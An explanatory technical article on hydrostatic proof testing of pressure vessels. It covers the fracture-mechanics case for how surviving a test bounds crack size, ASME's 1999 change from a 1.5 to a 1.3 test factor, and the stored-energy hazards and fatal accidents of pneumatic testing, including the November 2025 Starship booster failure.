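# Hydrostatic proof testing of pressure vessels and what surviving the test shows about cracks

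## What a proof test is and how a crack breaks a pressure vessel

A pressure vessel is a closed container, such as a boiler drum, gas cylinder, chemical reactor or rocket tank, that holds a gas or liquid at a pressure well above that of the surrounding air. Before a new vessel enters service, its maker normally gives it a proof test, loading the finished vessel above the highest load it should meet in use to show that it survives. The usual form is the hydrostatic test. Workers fill the vessel with water, let the air out, and pump in a little more water until the pressure reaches a set multiple of the design pressure, the pressure for which the designers sized the wall. They hold that pressure for a while and check the welds and joints for drips, bulges and cracks. The multiple, called the test factor, is typically between 1.1 and 1.5, according to *Significant Issues in Proof Testing* (1994),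 a review for NASA by Chell, McClung and colleagues.

Leaks are the easiest thing to find this way, and the hold exists mainly to give them time to show. The stress in the wall determines how severe the test is, as Oil & Gas Journal's *Study questions specified hydrotest hold time's value* points out for pipelines. A test can also expose large mistakes in design, material or welding. *Guidelines for Pressure Vessel Safety Assessment* (Yukawa, 1990), a handbook for American workplace safety inspectors, lists wrong steel, faulty heat treatment, sharp changes of thickness and undetected weld defects among the faults that a new vessel may carry. Most of these faults go into service with the vessel because, according to the handbook, usually only gross errors make it fail the hydrostatic test.

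Surviving the test also shows that any crack in the wall is smaller than a certain size. Explaining why takes a little mechanics.

### The stress in a sound wall

Imagine slicing a cylindrical vessel in half along its length. The pressure inside pushes the two halves apart with a force equal to the pressure times the diameter times the length. Two strips of wall hold them together, one on each side. Dividing the force by the area of the strips gives the hoop stress, the tension that runs around the circumference:

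hoop stress = (pressure × diameter) / (2 × wall thickness)

A vessel 2 metres across with a wall 100 millimetres thick, working at 15 megapascals (MPa), or about 150 times atmospheric pressure, has a hoop stress of 150 MPa. The tension along the axis is only half as large, so the main concern is a lengthwise crack, which the hoop stress pulls open.

Steel under moderate stress is elastic, meaning it returns to its original shape when the stress is removed. Above its yield strength, it keeps some of the stretch permanently. Pipeline testers can watch for yielding by plotting pump strokes against pressure, as Kiefner and Maxey (2014) describe in *The Benefits and Limitations of Hydrostatic Testing*. The plot stays straight while the steel is elastic and bends when some of the pipe starts to yield or a leak opens. Kiefner and Maxey suggest stopping when each step in pressure takes twice as many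 strokes as it did at the start.

Under the American rules that Yukawa described, the design stress for ordinary vessel steels was at most a quarter of the tensile strength (the stress at which a plain test bar breaks). A sound, simple cylinder would therefore burst at roughly four times its design pressure and should easily survive a test at 1.5 times that pressure. Yet vessels have burst in service at ordinary pressures. LibreTexts' *Introduction to Fracture Mechanics* explains that once a crack reaches a critical length, it can run catastrophically through a structure even when the overall stress is far below what would make the metal yield.

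### How a crack changes the sum

Cracked metal can fail by ductile or brittle fracture. In ductile fracture, the metal around the crack tip yields and stretches, and the crack tears forward slowly as the load rises. In brittle fracture, the crack runs through the wall almost at once, with little stretching and no warning. According to Yukawa, brittle failure requires a crack or crack-like flaw, high stress at that location, and a material with low resistance to cracking. The same steel can be ductile when warm and brittle when cold. This mattered in 1965, when an ammonia vessel meant for a plant at Immingham broke during its hydrostatic test at the maker's works.

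Fracture mechanics, the branch of engineering that deals with cracked parts, puts the load on a crack tip into a single number, the stress intensity factor K:

K = Y × σ × √(π × a)

Here σ (sigma) is the stress the wall would carry without the crack, such as the hoop stress. The crack size, a, is usually the depth of a crack that starts at a surface, or half the length of one that goes right through the wall. Y is a dimensionless number, typically near 1, that accounts for the shape of the crack and of the part. Because K depends on the square root of a, its unit is MPa√m. K doubles if the stress doubles or if the crack becomes four times as large.

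The crack starts to run when K reaches a limit that belongs to the material, its fracture toughness. ECSS (1999), the European body for space standards, defines it in just this way, as the stress intensity at which a crack begins to propagate unstably. K describes the loading and toughness describes the metal, and an engineer can measure toughness on a small cracked specimen and use it for a large vessel. That transfer is the practical value of the whole method. Setting K equal to the toughness and solving for a gives the critical crack size, the smallest crack that would cause fracture at a given stress:

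critical crack size = (1/π) × (toughness / (Y × σ))²

Suppose the steel of the example vessel is in a fairly brittle state, with a toughness of 45 MPa√m, and take Y as 1. At the working stress of 150 MPa, the critical crack is about 29 mm deep, less than a third of the wall thickness. A 20 mm crack gives a K of 38 MPa√m at that stress, so the vessel holds. At 1.5 times the working pressure, the same crack gives a K of 56 MPa√m, and the vessel breaks. With a 10 mm crack, K reaches only 40 MPa√m in the test, so the vessel survives.

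### Cracks that grow while the vessel still holds

A crack below the critical size is safe for the moment, but it may not stay that size. Engineers call its slow advance subcritical growth. In fatigue, each cycle of loading, for instance each time operators fill and empty the vessel, moves the tip forward by a tiny amount. The usual description is the Paris law, after the American engineer Paul Paris:

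da/dN = C × (ΔK)^m

The left side is the growth per cycle. ΔK is the difference between the highest and lowest K in the cycle, and C and m are constants fitted to laboratory measurements. For many steels m is around 3. At that value, when a crack becomes four times as deep, its ΔK doubles and it grows eight times as fast, so a growing crack is small for most of its life.

In stress corrosion, steady tension and a corrosive chemical together make a crack grow, even without load cycles. The crack's speed depends on K, and in favourable cases it does not grow when K is below a threshold. Yukawa emphasises that stress corrosion occurs only if the material is susceptible, the chemical is aggressive and the stress is high enough. Hot caustic soda, ammonia and wet hydrogen sulphide can all cause it in ordinary steel.

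### What survival implies

The basic relation now takes two lines. In service at stress σ, the critical crack satisfies

toughness = Y × σ × √(π × critical size)

In the test the stress is higher by the test factor f. The largest crack that could be present and still let the vessel survive, the screened crack size, satisfies

toughness = Y × f × σ × √(π × screened size)

If toughness and Y are the same on both occasions, they cancel along with the stress, and what remains is

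screened size / critical size = 1 / f²

| Test factor | Screened size as a share of the critical size | Screened crack in the example | Room left before 29 mm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 44% | 13 mm | 16 mm |
| 1.3 | 59% | 17 mm | 12 mm |
| 1.1 | 83% | 24 mm | 5 mm |

The ratio depends heavily on the test factor, but not on the steel, the size of the vessel or the working pressure. Lowering the factor from 1.5 to 1.3 removes about a quarter of the room for crack growth, and lowering it further to 1.1 removes more than half of what is left.

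The argument built on this relation has three steps:

1. The vessel survived, so it held no crack larger than the screened size at the time of the test.
2. The screened size is smaller than the critical size in service, and the gap between them is room for growth.
3. Growth in service uses up that room, at a rate that an engineer can calculate if the growth law is known.

A crack of the screened size is the worst case that could remain after the test. Most vessels will have much smaller cracks or none, which is why AFGROW's *Description of the Proof Test Method*, from a handbook on damage-tolerant design, calls the resulting interval a minimum.

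Engineers used proof tests long before they could calculate remaining life from the results. According to Chell and colleagues, a test before 1959 could expose poor material or workmanship, but a pass had no quantitative meaning for later service. The calculation of remaining life dates from that year, and Tiffany and Masters published it in 1965. There was already good practical evidence that testing to high pressures worked. Kiefner and Maxey recount how in the early 1950s the Texas Eastern company took over pipelines from the Second World War that had been failing repeatedly from manufacturing defects. On advice from the research institute Battelle, it tested them to 100 to 109% of the specified minimum yield strength, the lowest yield strength that the pipe's specification allows. The pipelines broke hundreds of times during the tests, but afterwards none failed in service from a manufacturing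 defect. The operators still could not calculate how large a flaw might remain or how long it would take to grow.

Kiefner and Maxey give such figures for pipelines, as curves for one size and grade of pipe. In that pipe, a flaw halfway through the wall can be up to 10 inches long without failing at the operating pressure. After a test at 1.25 times that pressure, the longest possible half-depth flaw is about 4.5 inches. Similarly, a 10-inch flaw that could have been 50% of the wall deep before the test can now be only about 32% deep. The ratio of these depths is 64%, which matches 1/f² for f = 1.25. The match is partly luck, because for a flaw of fixed depth the permitted length shrinks to 45%, a much larger reduction than the simple relation suggests.

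The formula for K works best for brittle materials, where the metal stays elastic nearly everywhere. Fortunately, as Chell and colleagues remark, these are also the materials most likely to break in service. The formula is less reliable for tough steel, because a cracked section may fail by yielding right across before K reaches the toughness. *Proof-Test-Based Life Prediction of High-Toughness Pressure Vessels* reports experiments on two steel pipes with long cracks through the wall. One failed in a hydrostatic test, and the other failed under repeated loading after such a test. The elastic formula underestimated the size of crack that could survive the test and, where the test pressure was low, overestimated the life that followed. Both errors make a vessel seem safer than it is. A calculation based on yielding of the whole section predicted the crack size correctly.

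### What has to be true for the argument to hold

Four assumptions sit underneath the three steps, and each of them can fail.

The metal must be no tougher during the test than it is later. If the two toughnesses differ, the ratio of screened to critical size becomes (toughness in the test / toughness in service)² / f². Steel that is 1.5 times as tough during the test as in service cancels the whole benefit of a test factor of 1.5. Temperature is the most obvious cause of such a difference, but toughness also varies with thickness and loading rate, and from place to place in one vessel. A crack tip may sit in tougher metal during the test and later grow into metal that is less tough. NASA's *Fracture Control Implementation Handbook for Spaceflight Hardware* (2023) therefore advises analysts to use an upper-bound toughness when they calculate what a test has screened, whereas in a normal strength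 calculation the low value is the cautious one. Where nobody has measured an upper bound, Goyal, Rome and colleagues, in *Best Practices, Lessons Learned, and Examples on the Application of Damage Tolerance*, recommend multiplying the toughness by 1.3. With the critical size still based on the ordinary toughness, this raises the screened crack after a test at 1.5 from 44% to 75% of critical. After a test at 1.3 the screened crack is 100% of critical, so the test no longer guarantees any room for growth.

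The test must also load the crack in the way that service does. A vessel may be most highly stressed during start-up, when hot fluid meets a cold wall and uneven expansion adds stresses that a water pressure test at a steady temperature does not reproduce. Where this happens, the true test factor can be well below the one calculated from pressure alone, possibly below 1. NASA describes a subtler problem with the stresses that welding locks into the metal. Assuming that these stresses are large and tensile may seem cautious, but it can lead an analyst to underestimate the crack that survived. Such stresses would have helped to break the vessel in the test, so including them gives a smaller surviving crack. If they were not actually present, a larger crack could have survived.

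A test can also weaken a vessel if it enlarges a crack without causing a failure. Kiefner and Maxey describe an experiment on a single piece of 36-inch pipe with six machined flaws of equal length and graded depth. The experimenters raised the pressure until the deepest flaw failed. The next deepest had reached an estimated 97% of its own failure pressure, and had torn so far that it was now deeper than the failed flaw had been at the start. In similar specimens that could be pressurised again, flaws like this often failed at a lower pressure than they had already survived, which is called a pressure reversal. In the records of one pipeline test, a reversal of 1% occurred about once in 15 pressurisations and one of 3% about once in 1,000. After a test at 1.25 times operating pressure, a failure in normal operation would require a reversal of 20%. Kiefner and Maxey consider this extremely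 unlikely, though they know of one reversal of 62%. The risk is greatest when many flaws have failed during the test, and very small when none has.

Finally, the engineer must know how fast cracks grow in the vessel's service conditions. The constants in the Paris law come from tests on specimens in a particular environment, and the number of cycles comes from a forecast of how the plant will run. Yukawa warns that both can change if temperatures and pressures start to vary more often or the process fluid changes slightly, and that the owner may not realise these changes affect the steel. The proof test doesn't protect against them, since it fixes only the starting size of the crack. Goyal and colleagues point out that a crack in a rocket engine can pass the proof test, last through a test firing, and still cause a failure in flight. Under the requirements they discuss, engineers are not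 allowed to use the proof-test argument to verify the safe life of a metallic pressure vessel in a spacecraft.

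## The American boiler and pressure vessel code: from 1.5 to 1.3 times the rated pressure

In the United States, the test factor for most boilers and pressure vessels comes from the Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). In 1911 the society appointed a committee to write standard rules for building boilers and other pressure vessels and caring for them in service. The committee's rules for stationary boilers appeared in ASME's *Report of the committee to formulate standard specifications* (1914). In 1925 the society adopted another section for unfired vessels, which hold pressure but have no furnace to raise steam, such as air tanks and chemical reactors.

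States and cities gave the rules legal force by adopting them. ASME's *Rules for Construction of Unfired Pressure Vessels* (1944), the 1943 edition of the unfired section, required an inspector from a state, a city or an insurance company to examine most vessels at least twice, with the final inspection during the hydrostatic test. The basic test pressure was 1.5 times the maximum allowable working pressure (MAWP), the rated limit that the maker stamps on the vessel, but welded vessels had a separate test paragraph. The committee wanted its rules to leave a margin for deterioration so that a vessel would have a reasonably long and safe working life.

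### The test rules in the 2021 edition

Section I of the code covers power boilers, and Section VIII, Division 1 covers most other vessels. *Equivalent Safety Evaluation of the 2021 Edition* (Lower, Oland and Rose, 2022) quotes the test rules for both.

Under paragraph PG-99, a boiler maker tests in two stages. The maker first raises the pressure gradually to at least 1.5 times the maximum allowable working pressure (MAWP), without having to look closely for leaks. The maker may then lower the pressure to the MAWP and hold it there during a careful examination. The general stress through the wall must not exceed 90% of the yield strength at any time during the test. The code permits a working stress of up to two thirds of yield, but a boiler designed to that limit would reach 100% of yield at 1.5 times the MAWP. Lower and colleagues calculate that the designer has to keep the working stress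 at or below 60% of yield for the boiler to be tested at the full pressure.

For other vessels, paragraph UG-99 sets the minimum test pressure:

test pressure = 1.3 × MAWP × (allowable stress at test temperature / allowable stress at design temperature)

After the test, all joints and connections are inspected with the vessel still at no less than the test pressure divided by 1.3. The vessel fails if it leaks anywhere except at temporary seals. The maker and the inspector can agree to replace this inspection with a gas leak test, provided the vessel will not hold a lethal substance and any welds that assembly will hide have already been checked. Makers need the user's permission to paint the welds before the test, because paint can mask a leak. Neither paragraph sets a minimum time at the test pressure. UG-99 also sets no upper limit on the pressure, but the inspector may reject a vessel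 if the test visibly distorts it.

The ratio of stresses in the formula corrects for hot service. Steel is weaker when hot, so a vessel for hot service needs a thicker wall than a cold vessel at the same pressure. A cold test at the usual multiple of the rated pressure would put little stress on that thicker wall. ASME gave an example in 1943 of a riveted vessel rated at 200 pounds per square inch (psi) and 900°F, or about 480°C. The code allowed a stress in the steel of 4,400 psi at that temperature and 11,000 psi when cold. A test at 1.5 times 200 psi would have stressed the wall to 6,600 psi, well below the 11,000 psi allowed when cold. The rule therefore multiplied the rated pressure by 11,000/4,400 to get 500 psi, and then by 1.5 to get a test pressure of 750 psi.

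The test pressure in this example is 3.75 times the working pressure. If the steel were equally tough hot and cold, the inverse-square relation would put the largest crack that could survive the test at only 7% of the critical size, so the correction makes the cold test much better at screening cracks. But the test can't reproduce later service at 900°F, where steel slowly stretches and can crack under a steady load.

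A vessel may contain several steels with different ratios, and the maker uses the lowest. If one steel has a ratio of 1.0 and another has a ratio of 1.5, the test pressure is 1.3 times the MAWP, and the second steel reaches only 87% of the stress the code allows it when cold. Its test stress is still 1.3 times its working stress, so the crack argument applies to it with the ordinary factor of 1.3.

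Corrosion can reduce the factor further. Designers often add a corrosion allowance, a few millimetres of steel that they expect the vessel's contents to eat away, so the wall is thicker during the test than it will be late in the vessel's life. If a 20 mm wall includes a 3 mm allowance, the stress at a given pressure will be 20/17 times as high once the allowance is gone. A test at 1.3 times the MAWP therefore produces only 1.1 times the final working stress. The largest crack that could survive the test is then 82% of the eventual critical size, compared with the 59% implied by the nominal factor. Under UG-99, the user and the maker can agree on a higher test pressure calculated from the full thickness of the new wall, which in this example would restore the factor of 1.3.

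### Why ASME changed the design stress in 1999

Until 1999 the factor for these vessels was 1.5, as it still is for boilers. In the 1999 addenda, a set of amendments to the code, ASME lowered the factor and raised the stress allowed in service.

Below the temperatures at which steel slowly stretches under load, its allowable stress is either the tensile strength divided by a design factor or two thirds of the yield strength, whichever is lower. The addenda reduced the design factor from 4.0 to 3.5 and did not change the yield limit.

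A 1998 guide to Section I by Martin Bernstein and Lloyd Yoder, excerpted in *ASME Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code Evaluation and Equivalence Study* (Oland, Lower and Rose, 2017), describes how the design factor changed. ASME had already lowered it once, from 5 to 4, to save steel during the Second World War. By the 1990s most other countries based their design stresses on yield strength alone. Their manufacturers could use thinner walls, which put users of the ASME code at a disadvantage in world markets. In 1996 the Pressure Vessel Research Council, a research group close to the code committees, began to examine whether a lower factor would be safe. It reviewed the improvements in boiler and vessel construction since the early 1940s and reported in favour of lowering it.

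*Adjusting the Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code* (Hendrix Group Reporter, 2000), a summary of an article in ASME's magazine, lists the technical grounds as better steelmaking, welding and nondestructive inspection, and advances in fracture toughness technology. Bernstein and Yoder also credit earlier reductions in design margins to the quality control systems that the code imposed in 1973 and a long record of satisfactory service.

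Bernstein and Yoder record little opposition. ASME had first released the higher stresses in mid-1998 for a limited group of materials, through interim rulings called code cases. Some jurisdictions had difficulty with this interim procedure because they were reluctant to accept code cases or had no quick way to adopt them, but Bernstein and Yoder mention no technical objection to the new stresses.

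Neither account explains why the test factor had to fall as well. ASME seems to have wanted to keep the test stress about the same. For a steel whose tensile strength sets the design stress, the old test stress was 1.5/4.0, or 37.5%, of the tensile strength, and the new one is 1.3/3.5, or 37.1%. ASME had not done this when the wartime change cut the design factor from 5 to 4. The test factor was 1.5 in both the 1943 and the 1992 editions, so the test stress rose by a quarter along with the working stress.

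Two other limits may have influenced the choice of 1.3. At a factor of 1.5, a vessel designed to two thirds of yield reaches its yield strength in the test, and Oland and colleagues point out that any higher pressure could distort it permanently. The 1999 change brought more steels to that limit, because the yield rule now set the design stress for steels with a yield strength below 43% of their tensile strength, up from 37.5%. The lower limit comes from relief valves, which may let the pressure in a vessel reach 1.21 times the MAWP during a fire. A factor of 1.3 keeps the test pressure slightly above this.

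### The arithmetic for a common steel

A widely used grade of carbon steel plate has a specified tensile strength of 70 ksi and a yield strength of 38 ksi. (One ksi is a thousand pounds per square inch, or about 6.9 MPa.) Two thirds of its yield strength is 25.3 ksi, so the tensile strength sets the allowable stress both before and after the change. The allowable stress rose from 17.5 to 20 ksi, so a wall that had to be 50 mm thick can now be about 44 mm.

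The table compares an ordinary vessel before and after 1999 with a boiler of the same steel. ASME raised the boiler's design stress but kept its test factor at 1.5. The crack sizes use an assumed toughness of 45 MPa√m and a Y of 1, as in the previous section's example, and apply to a wall thick enough to contain such cracks.

| | Vessel before 1999 | Vessel since 1999 | Boiler since 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|
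| Working stress | 17.5 ksi | 20 ksi | 20 ksi |
| Test factor | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Test stress | 26.25 ksi | 26.0 ksi | 30 ksi |
| Test stress as a share of yield | 69% | 68% | 79% |
| Critical crack in service | 44.3 mm | 33.9 mm | 33.9 mm |
| Screened crack | 19.7 mm | 20.1 mm | 15.1 mm |
| Critical size / screened size | 2.25 | 1.69 | 2.25 |
| Room for growth | 24.6 mm | 13.8 mm | 18.8 mm |

The test on an ordinary vessel is almost exactly as severe as it was, and it screens out almost the same cracks. But the vessel now works at a higher stress, so a smaller crack will break it in service. The largest crack that can survive the test therefore has 44% less room to grow before the vessel fails.

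The guaranteed life falls by more than this, because a crack also grows faster at the higher stress. With the Paris law and an exponent m of 3, adding up the growth from the screened size to the critical size gives a simple result for a vessel that operators repeatedly fill to its working pressure and empty:

guaranteed cycles ∝ (test stress − working stress) / (working stress)³

The number of cycles falls by 54% for the vessel in the table but by 23% for the boiler, even though the ratio of crack sizes has not changed. Keeping the factor of 1.5 for ordinary vessels would thus have recovered more than half of the loss, with the test stress still far below yield.

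The result is different for a steel whose allowable stress is set by its yield strength. A steel with the same tensile strength but a yield strength of only 25 ksi, which is typical of low-carbon stainless steel, had an allowable stress of 16.7 ksi before 1999 and still does, so the change did not allow a thinner wall. The test stress has dropped from 25 to 21.7 ksi, or from 100% to 87% of yield. The critical crack is the same size as before the change, but the screened crack is a third larger. The ratio between them again falls from 2.25 to 1.69, and the guaranteed number of cycles falls by 40%.

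The reasons ASME's supporters gave for the change concern how likely a vessel is to contain a crack. Better welding produces fewer cracks, and better inspection finds more of the rest. Tougher steel tolerates larger cracks but does not change the ratio of critical to screened crack size. After 1999, the safety of an ordinary vessel therefore depended more on the quality of welding and inspection and less on what the test could guarantee.

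### Other codes, other factors

Section VIII also has a Division 2, with alternative rules that rely more on detailed stress analysis. Its test factor went up in 2007 and came back down in 2019, and Lower and colleagues explain why. The 2004 edition required 1.25 times the MAWP. For 2007 the committee borrowed the formula of the European Pressure Equipment Directive, the European Union's law on such equipment. Under the directive, the test pressure must be at least the greater of two values:

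- 1.43 times the maximum allowable pressure
- 1.25 times the heaviest loading in service, taking both pressure and temperature into account

When Division 2 multiplied the 1.25 factor by the ratio of allowable stresses, the result exceeded 1.43 only if the steel was allowed at least 14% more stress in the test than at its design temperature. In practice, the 1.43 factor applied to cold vessels and the 1.25 factor to hot ones.

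The European factor of 1.43 was hard to reconcile with another American rule. Division 2 limits the stress in the test to 95% of yield, and a vessel designed to two thirds of yield reaches 95.3% at 1.43 times its rated pressure. A maker would have had to hit the required pressure almost exactly or design the vessel for a slightly lower stress. The committee also thought it was burdensome to impose the European factor on vessels that would never go to Europe. In 2019 it returned to a factor of 1.25, multiplied by the ratio of allowable stresses.

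| Rules | Factor for a cold vessel | Test stress if the working stress is two thirds of yield | Screened size as a share of the critical size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section I | 1.5 | 100% of yield (over the 90% cap) | 44% |
| Section VIII, Division 1, before 1999 | 1.5 | 100% | 44% |
| Section VIII, Division 1, since 1999 | 1.3 | 87% | 59% |
| Section VIII, Division 2, since 2019 | 1.25 | 83% | 64% |
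| European directive | 1.43 | 95% | 49% |

For a European vessel and a Division 2 vessel made of the same brittle steel and run at the same working stress, passing the test would guarantee room for crack growth equal to 51% of the critical size in the European vessel and 36% in the Division 2 vessel. Yet the arguments that Lower and colleagues report for moving between test factors of 1.25 and 1.43 concern yielding, trade and convenience.

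### How much the code test shows about cracks in tough steel

The committees had some excuse for leaving cracks out of the discussion. The examples use a toughness of 45 MPa√m, which describes steel in a fairly brittle state. Good plate steel is much tougher when warm, and 200 MPa√m is a reasonable assumed value. With that toughness and the test stress of 26 ksi, the formula for critical crack size gives a screened crack about 400 mm deep. Even at 100 MPa√m, the depth is 99 mm. Both depths exceed the wall thickness of many vessels, which is 25 or 50 mm.

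If the calculated depth of a screened crack is greater than the wall thickness, a crack of any depth could be present without causing brittle fracture in the test. Other kinds of failure limit the crack first. If it goes right through the wall, the vessel leaks and the inspector sees water. If it is long and goes most of the way through, the thin strip of metal behind it may yield and tear. A short, deep crack could survive both the pressure and the examination. At this test stress, the simple formula sets a limit within the wall only if the toughness is below about 71 MPa√m for a 50 mm wall, or about 50 MPa√m for a 25 mm wall.

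In tough steel, then, the code test is mainly a check on strength, leaks and workmanship, and Lower and colleagues describe its purpose in much the same way. A factor of 1.3 serves these purposes nearly as well as 1.5 did. The drawback is for vessels whose steel is brittle at the test temperature, because surviving the test puts a useful limit on crack size only in these vessels, and a lower test pressure lets larger cracks survive.

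## Testing with gas instead of water: stored energy and accidents

Makers normally test with water because water under pressure stores very little energy that could throw pieces if the vessel breaks. Air or nitrogen at the same pressure stores hundreds of times as much. A test with gas, called a pneumatic test, loads the wall and any crack in it just as water does, so the main reason to prefer water is the safety of people nearby.

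### The energy in water and in air

Take a vessel that holds 10 cubic metres at an absolute pressure of 10 MPa. Water has a bulk modulus (its resistance to being squeezed) of about 2,200 MPa, so 10 MPa shrinks it by only 0.45%, or 45 litres. The pressure rises steadily from almost nothing as the pump forces in those extra litres, which is why the formula has a 2 in it:

energy in water = pressure² × volume / (2 × bulk modulus)

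This comes to 0.23 megajoules (MJ).

For gas, ASME's *Stored Energy Calculations for Pneumatic Pressure Test* (2008), an appendix to the society's repair standard PCC-2, gives a formula for the work the gas can do as it expands to atmospheric pressure without taking in heat:

energy in gas = pressure × volume / (k − 1) × [1 − (atmospheric pressure / pressure)^((k − 1)/k)]

Here k is the ratio of the gas's heat capacity at constant pressure to that at constant volume, which is 1.4 for air and nitrogen. The formula gives 183 MJ for the air, about 800 times the figure for water. ASME counts 4.27 MJ as a kilogram of TNT, so the energy stored in the air is equivalent to 43 kg of TNT and that in the water to about 50 grams.

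Water loses its pressure once a few tens of litres have escaped through a crack, whereas air continues to exert pressure until it has expanded to about 27 times its original volume.

The formula treats the gas as ideal. According to an article in the trade magazine Chemical Engineering, this is inaccurate at high test pressures and errs on the unsafe side, so the article's figures for pipe sections use measured properties of nitrogen.

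### Why a water test can still kill

The steel also stores energy, because the wall stretches like a spring. In a thin cylinder, this energy is roughly the hoop stress times the pressure times the volume, divided by the stiffness of steel (200,000 MPa). At a test stress of 180 MPa, the wall of the example vessel adds about 0.09 MJ. The steel and water together hold 0.31 MJ, enough to lift a one-tonne piece of steel about 30 metres if all the energy went into lifting it. The Immingham ammonia vessel threw fragments even though it was full of water.

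Air left in the vessel adds to the stored energy. In a test at 10 MPa, air would have to fill about an eighth of the vessel before pumping to double the energy stored in the fluid. At 2 MPa the water stores far less energy, so an initial air pocket of 0.6% of the vessel's volume is enough to double it. This is a good reason to vent the vessel carefully, even for a test at modest pressure.

A compilation of accidents from Fermilab, the American particle physics laboratory, includes a compressed-air explosion that killed one technician and slightly injured another about 3 metres away. Water at about 325 psi (2.2 MPa) had leaked past a valve and compressed the air in a supply pipe behind a flange. Investigators estimated that the stored energy was equivalent to about 0.4 kg of TNT.

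A similar accident happened during a water test in October 1991, according to *One employee killed, another injured by explosion*, a record from OSHA, the American workplace safety agency. Two workers testing a superheater, the part of a boiler that heats steam further, noticed a leak near a cap but could not find exactly where it was. They raised the pressure to about 2,150 psi, and expanding air blew the cap off.

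Pressurized water can kill even without air in the system. In 1999 a gasket failed during a hydrostatic test of a cooling coil, and a jet of water struck a 43-year-old assembler in the chest. He died the same day, according to the Oklahoma FACE Program, which investigates fatal accidents at work.

### When and how the code allows gas

Paragraph UG-100 of ASME's Section VIII, Division 1 allows a gas test in two situations. The first is when the vessel or its supports cannot safely carry the weight of the water, which is 10 tonnes for the example vessel. The second is when the vessel is hard to dry and will hold contents that cannot tolerate traces of the test liquid. In that case, the vessel's parts should already have had a water test where possible.

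One compromise for large low-pressure storage tanks is to test with water and gas together. Yukawa notes that the American Petroleum Institute's rules for these tanks accept such a test at 1.25 times the nominal pressure rating. Water in the lower part of the tank leaves less room for gas.

The conditions for a full gas test under Section VIII differ from those for water in several ways:

- The test factor is 1.1 instead of 1.3, with the same correction for hot service. Before the 1999 addenda it was 1.25.
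- The maker raises the pressure gradually to no more than half the test pressure, then in steps of about a tenth. Before anyone inspects the vessel, the maker lowers the pressure to the test pressure divided by 1.1.
- The metal must be at least 30°F (17°C) warmer than the lowest temperature for which the vessel is rated, to reduce the risk of brittle fracture.
- Before the test, inspectors must check the welds around openings, and the larger welds that attach other parts, for cracks.

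PCC-2 adds a minimum distance for people. The tester converts the stored energy to kilograms of TNT and calculates

distance in metres = 20 × (mass of TNT)^(1/3)

For the example vessel this gives 70 metres. The distance must also be at least 30 metres for energies up to 135.5 MJ, and at least 60 metres from there to 271 MJ. Above 271 MJ only the formula applies. If a site does not have the space, the tester may replace the 20 with a smaller number from a table of expected harm. The distances below are for the example vessel.

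| Multiplier | Distance | Harm to people | Damage to buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 70 m | None listed | Glass windows |
| 12 | 42 m | Burst eardrums | Concrete block panels |
| 6 | 21 m | Lung damage | Brick walls |
| 2 | 7 m | Death | None listed |

These figures describe the blast. Steel fragments can fly beyond the distance at which the blast does harm, and the Chemical Engineering article gives separate calculated ranges for fragments from brittle and ductile breaks.

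The distances can be awkward in a working plant. An engineer posting as Saucerito on an engineering forum described a chemical reactor rated at 740 psi, whose parts had already passed water tests. The plan was to check its flanged joints with nitrogen at 638 psi, and the PCC-2 calculation gave a radius of more than 600 feet (about 180 metres). Because the test would have stayed below the rated pressure, it could show only whether the joints leaked.

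Testers can divide a piping system into smaller sections to limit the stored energy in each. This may require too many tests to be practical, according to Wermac, a reference site on piping.

### Accidents with gas

A gas test can be fatal even at fairly low pressure. In February 1991, two millwrights were leak testing a 36-inch valve with air at 102 psi, although its maximum test pressure was 80 psi. The valve broke open around the disc, and one millwright died of head injuries while the other suffered a bruised thigh, according to OSHA's *One employee killed, one injued as pressurized valve fails*. A pressure of 102 psi acting on the whole area of a 36-inch disc would exert a force of about 47 tonnes.

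A small volume of compressed gas can also cause a fatal accident. OSHA's *Employee killed when struck by ruptured pressurized tank* describes a 1989 leak check on a heating system that included a 1,000-gallon tank, built to store liquid at atmospheric pressure. Antifreeze filled at least three quarters of the tank. A worker was further opening the valve on a line from a 130 psi air compressor when one end of the tank ruptured. The tank flew 8 to 10 feet and struck him, throwing him through a doorway and killing him.

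A third accident happened at the full test pressure. In July 2009 workers were testing a new pipeline meter station with nitrogen, and had found numerous leaks as they raised the pressure. They reached the required 2,225 psi at about 3:25 p.m., and five minutes later the reading had dropped by 20 psi. One worker had handed over the test table to another and was walking away when the door blew off a separator, one of the system's two pressure vessels. The accident was fatal, and SAFTENG's *OSHA cites employer for doing pneumatic pressure testing* reports that OSHA cited the employer for using gas rather than water. By the PCC-2 formula, each cubic metre of nitrogen at that pressure stores about as much energy as 7 kg of TNT.

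None of these accounts mentions a hidden crack. The valve was over its limit, the tank was never meant to hold pressure, and a door came off the separator. Calculating crack sizes would not have helped the people nearby, but keeping them farther away might have.

Canadian investigators have also found fault with the planning of such tests. WorkSafeBC (2014), British Columbia's safety regulator, concluded after one accident that the company's engineers had not recognised the danger of testing with air. The Safety Mag's *Quebec foreman dies after pressure test pipe becomes a projectile* reports that Quebec's regulator reached a similar conclusion about the foreman's death, and that adequate planning has to include working out the stored energy and the path a loose fitting or pipe would take.

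Gas can still be dangerous after a vessel passes a water test. *Pressure testing fatality* (2019) describes a 2005 case in which a steel vessel had just passed a water test at 150 psi. The water drained slowly because too little air could get in to replace it, so the supervisor and plant manager agreed to push it out with compressed air, a decision that led to a death.

### The Starship booster of November 2025

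On 21 November 2025 a gas test destroyed Booster 18, the first booster, or lower stage, that SpaceX had built to fly in a new version of its Starship rocket. SpaceX was testing the gas systems before the structural proof test. The booster held no propellant and had no engines yet. No one was hurt because SpaceX keeps people at a safe distance during such tests, according to the company's statement in *SpaceX's 1st 'Version 3' Super Heavy Starship booster buckles under pressure*.

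SpaceX gave no cause at first. NASASpaceflight (2025), a news site independent of NASA, looked at photographs of the damage and suspected one of the booster's composite overwrapped pressure vessels (COPVs), which are gas bottles with a thin liner inside a load-bearing winding of fibre and resin. Several sit under long fairings on the outside of the booster. One at the bottom of a fairing seemed to have exploded and set off the others, tearing a large hole in the liquid oxygen tank, though the site did not rule out a failed weld in the tank wall. A week later, NASASpaceflight (2025) called a bottle the likely cause.

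In February 2026, NASASpaceflight (2026) still described the involvement of that part of the booster as speculation. By then the test site had a new stand for testing the bottles before installation, to catch damage from manufacture, shipping or handling. The next booster passed the same kind of gas test that month, then went through several tests with very cold liquid.

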